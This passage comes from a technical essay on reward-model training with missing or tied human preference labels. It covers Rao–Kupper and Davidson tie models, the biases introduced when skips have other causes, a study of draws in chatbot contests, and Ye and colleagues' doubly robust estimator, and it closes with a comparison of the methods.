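so that people skip most often when the margin is zero. The loss for each pair that someone saw is then

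−log σ(winner's score − loser's score) − log[1 − q(d)] if they chose,

−log q(d) if they skipped.

A skip now pulls the margin towards zero. This loss must exclude pairs that nobody saw, because their missing labels do not reflect anyone's judgement. As in the medical setting, the skips cannot determine the scale of the log-odds, so the recorded preferences have to set the scale of the rewards.

The tie models of Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) use fixed curves instead. In Rao and Kupper's model, with perception threshold α and ν = e^α, the chance of a tie is

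(ν² − 1) × σ(d − α) × σ(−d − α).

Davidson's model keeps the odds among those who choose at e^d. As Chen and colleagues explain in their paper on ties, it also makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of the two preferences. This leads to

Pr(tie) = κ / [κ + cosh(d/2)],

where κ sets how common ties are and cosh(y) is (e^y + e^(−y))/2.

For small margins, the log-odds of a tie in Davidson's model are about log κ − d²/8. It is thus nearly the squared-margin model with ξ₁ fixed at −1/8. If equally good responses tie half the time (ν = 3 and κ = 1), the corresponding number in Rao and Kupper's model is −3/8, so ties become rare much sooner:

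| Margin | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson | A's share of the choices, Rao–Kupper | A's share of the choices, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.10 | 40% | 46% | 83% | 75% |
| 2.20 | 21% | 38% | 95% | 90% |
| 4.39 | 3% | 18% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Suppose ten people compare two responses, of whom three choose A, one chooses B and six declare a tie. Ignoring the ties gives odds of 3 to 1 and a margin of 1.10. With κ = 1, the margin that maximises Davidson's likelihood satisfies

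tanh(d/4) = (votes for A − votes for B) / (all votes, including ties) = 0.2,

which gives 0.81. Rao and Kupper's model gives 0.50. The corresponding Bradley–Terry probabilities for A are 75%, 69% and 62%, so the choice of tie model matters about as much as the decision to use ties at all. A single pair cannot show which model is right. If κ and ν are free, both can reproduce these ten votes exactly, and the developer must estimate them from many pairs with different margins.

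In Chen and colleagues' translation experiments, training on ties with a tie model made a policy's margins better at separating held-out tied pairs from clear ones. When the policy was trained only on clear pairs, Rao and Kupper's rule correctly classified 87% of clear pairs but 33% of ties from its margins. When the policy was trained on both kinds with Rao and Kupper's loss, the figures were 75% and 72%. The standard deviation of the second policy's margins on tied pairs was 1.3, about a tenth of the figure after training on clear pairs alone.

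These tied translations had small margins by construction, so the experiment could not test whether people who decline to choose do so because the margin is small. Liu and colleagues, who proposed a reward model with ties in the same year, list the lack of human data with ties as a limitation. The later video studies used ties that people declared, but did not record their reasons.

### When people skip for other reasons

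People may also skip because the texts are long or the subject is unfamiliar. Suppose 100 people see two long answers about tax law, and 60 of them skip the pair because they do not want to read it. Of the other 40, 36 prefer A and 4 prefer B. If the skippers would have split the same way, the true margin is log 9 ≈ 2.20, and ignoring the skips gives the right estimate. Davidson's model with κ = 1 lowers the estimate to 1.33, and Rao and Kupper's with ν = 3 lowers it to 0.78.

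The reward model would systematically underrate differences between long or technical answers, so a chatbot trained on it would be rewarded less for getting such answers right. More data would not help, because each new skip would introduce the same error.

A developer can add the other causes to the log-odds of a skip:

ξ₀ + ξ₁d² + ξ₂ × length + ξ₃ × unfamiliarity.

Long pairs with lopsided votes and many skips then raise ξ₂ instead of shrinking the margin. This requires a measure of familiarity, which the text alone can't provide because familiarity differs between people. If people who know the subject also have different preferences from those who don't, the missing votes are missing not at random (MNAR) and the formula is not enough. It is easier to offer separate buttons for "equally good", "too long" and "I don't know the subject", and to apply the skip loss only to the first.

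Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied draws in public contests where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. The usual rating systems move two chatbots' ratings closer together after a draw. Leaving out these updates improved predictions of later results, including draws, by an average of 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Similarity in ratings hardly affected how often two chatbots drew. In a sample of 3,000 contests, draws were 37% more likely for the questions an AI model rated easiest and 35% more likely for those it rated most objective.

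Tang and colleagues conclude that a draw is better evidence about the question than about the chatbots. This is a good reason not to treat a draw as a sign that two chatbots are equally capable. The argument matters less for a reward model, which compares two particular answers. A strong and a weak chatbot can both name the capital of France correctly, and the margin between those two answers is small. The study did not test length or unfamiliarity, so it does not show how common the tax-law problem is.

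### Weighting and doubly robust estimates

A developer can correct for how the recorded preferences were selected instead of interpreting the missing ones. If people see every pair with a predicted margin below 1 but only a random tenth of the other pairs, each vote on those other pairs gets a weight of 10. As with other MAR labels, these weights help when the model is too simple or when the developer is measuring its average accuracy. They cannot represent pairs that never get a recorded preference, such as those that developers always discard as ties.

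Ye and colleagues use unlabelled responses to make the training loss less noisy. They first train an auxiliary model, which is more flexible than the reward model and need not follow Bradley–Terry. Let p̂(x) be its probability that people prefer A in pair x, and ℓ(x, z) the reward model's loss if the preference is z. The loss that the auxiliary model expects is

ℓ̄(x) = p̂(x)ℓ(x, 1) + [1 − p̂(x)]ℓ(x, 2).

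For each labelled pair x, they then sample a new pair of responses x* to the same prompt and minimise the average of

ℓ(x, z) − ℓ̄(x) + ℓ̄(x*).

For example, suppose the average loss on the labelled pairs is 0.62 using the recorded preferences and 0.60 using the auxiliary model's predictions. If the predictions give an average loss of only 0.55 on the new pairs, the labelled pairs happened to be unusually hard, and the corrected loss is 0.62 − 0.60 + 0.55 = 0.57.

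If the labelled and new responses come from the same policy, the two added terms cancel on average, even when the auxiliary model is wrong. If the auxiliary model is right, the terms also remove some of the random variation. The new responses therefore add information only about what the policy tends to write, not about what people prefer.

Ye and colleagues prove that their method reduces the variance of the estimates when the reward model or the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but makes no difference in large samples when both are right. If both are right, the true rewards fit every pair, so it does not matter which pairs are common. Otherwise, the best approximation depends on where most pairs lie, which the new responses help to estimate.

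They also prove double robustness. If the reward model has the correct form, its estimates are consistent when either the reference policy (the assumed source of the responses) or the auxiliary model is correct. This guarantee is modest, because ordinary training would also be consistent if the reward model had the correct form.

In a simulation with film reviews, the average reward was about 0.95 out of 1 with both ingredients correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 with one correct, and below 0.8 with neither. Ye and colleagues then trained chatbots on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT as the judge, their method won 78% to 81% of comparisons with plain DPO and 53% to 64% with the strongest of nine competitors, depending on how much randomness the chatbots used. On summaries, where the reference policy did not match the source of the responses, it won more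 than half the comparisons, but by smaller margins.

Lower variance may not be the only reason for the impressive win rates. The auxiliary model is more flexible than the reward model, and training on the new pairs transfers some of what it has learned to the policy. None of the nine competing methods used new responses labelled by the auxiliary model, so the comparison does not separate this effect from that of lower variance.

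The method also assumes that the labelled pairs are typical of what the policy writes. If developers have discarded ties, the labelled pairs have larger margins than the new ones, and the correction treats this systematic difference as bad luck in sampling. The auxiliary model then has to fill in the close calls, although it learned from the same filtered votes. With known propensities, one can repair this by averaging

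ℓ̄(x) + [(1 − m) / Pr(m = 0 | x)] × [ℓ(x, z) − ℓ̄(x)]

over all pairs, labelled or not. Like weighting alone, this fails for pairs that never get a vote, and it does not undo a unanimity filter.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | Confident predictions are right and nearly everyone would agree with them | Some labelled pairs and many unlabelled responses | Gains in many experiments, mostly measured by accuracy in picking the winner |
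| Generative mixture | Winners and losers follow distributions of the assumed shape | A few labelled pairs, many unlabelled responses and suitable embeddings | Theory for normal classes, and indirect support from Lee and colleagues' cut-off method |
| Skip or tie model | People decline to choose because the margin is small | A record of who saw a pair and declined, preferably with reasons | Good results with constructed ties and some with declared ties |
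| Doubly robust estimator | The labelled pairs are typical of a known policy, or their propensities are known | New responses from that policy and an auxiliary model | Ye and colleagues' proofs, simulation and AI-judged comparisons |

Pseudo-labelling has the most experimental support, but most of that evidence is benchmark accuracy, which cannot reveal inflated margins. The tie models have been tested on fewer tasks, but those tests measured the margins of close pairs.

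The reason a preference is missing should narrow the choice of method. If nobody saw the pair, a skip model has no data to learn from, and the realistic options are pseudo-labels or a doubly robust estimator. If people saw the pair and said that the responses were equally good, a tie model is the better choice, because pseudo-labelling would replace their answer with the model's guess. Both situations can occur in the same data set, and a developer can use a different loss for each if someone recorded which pairs people saw.
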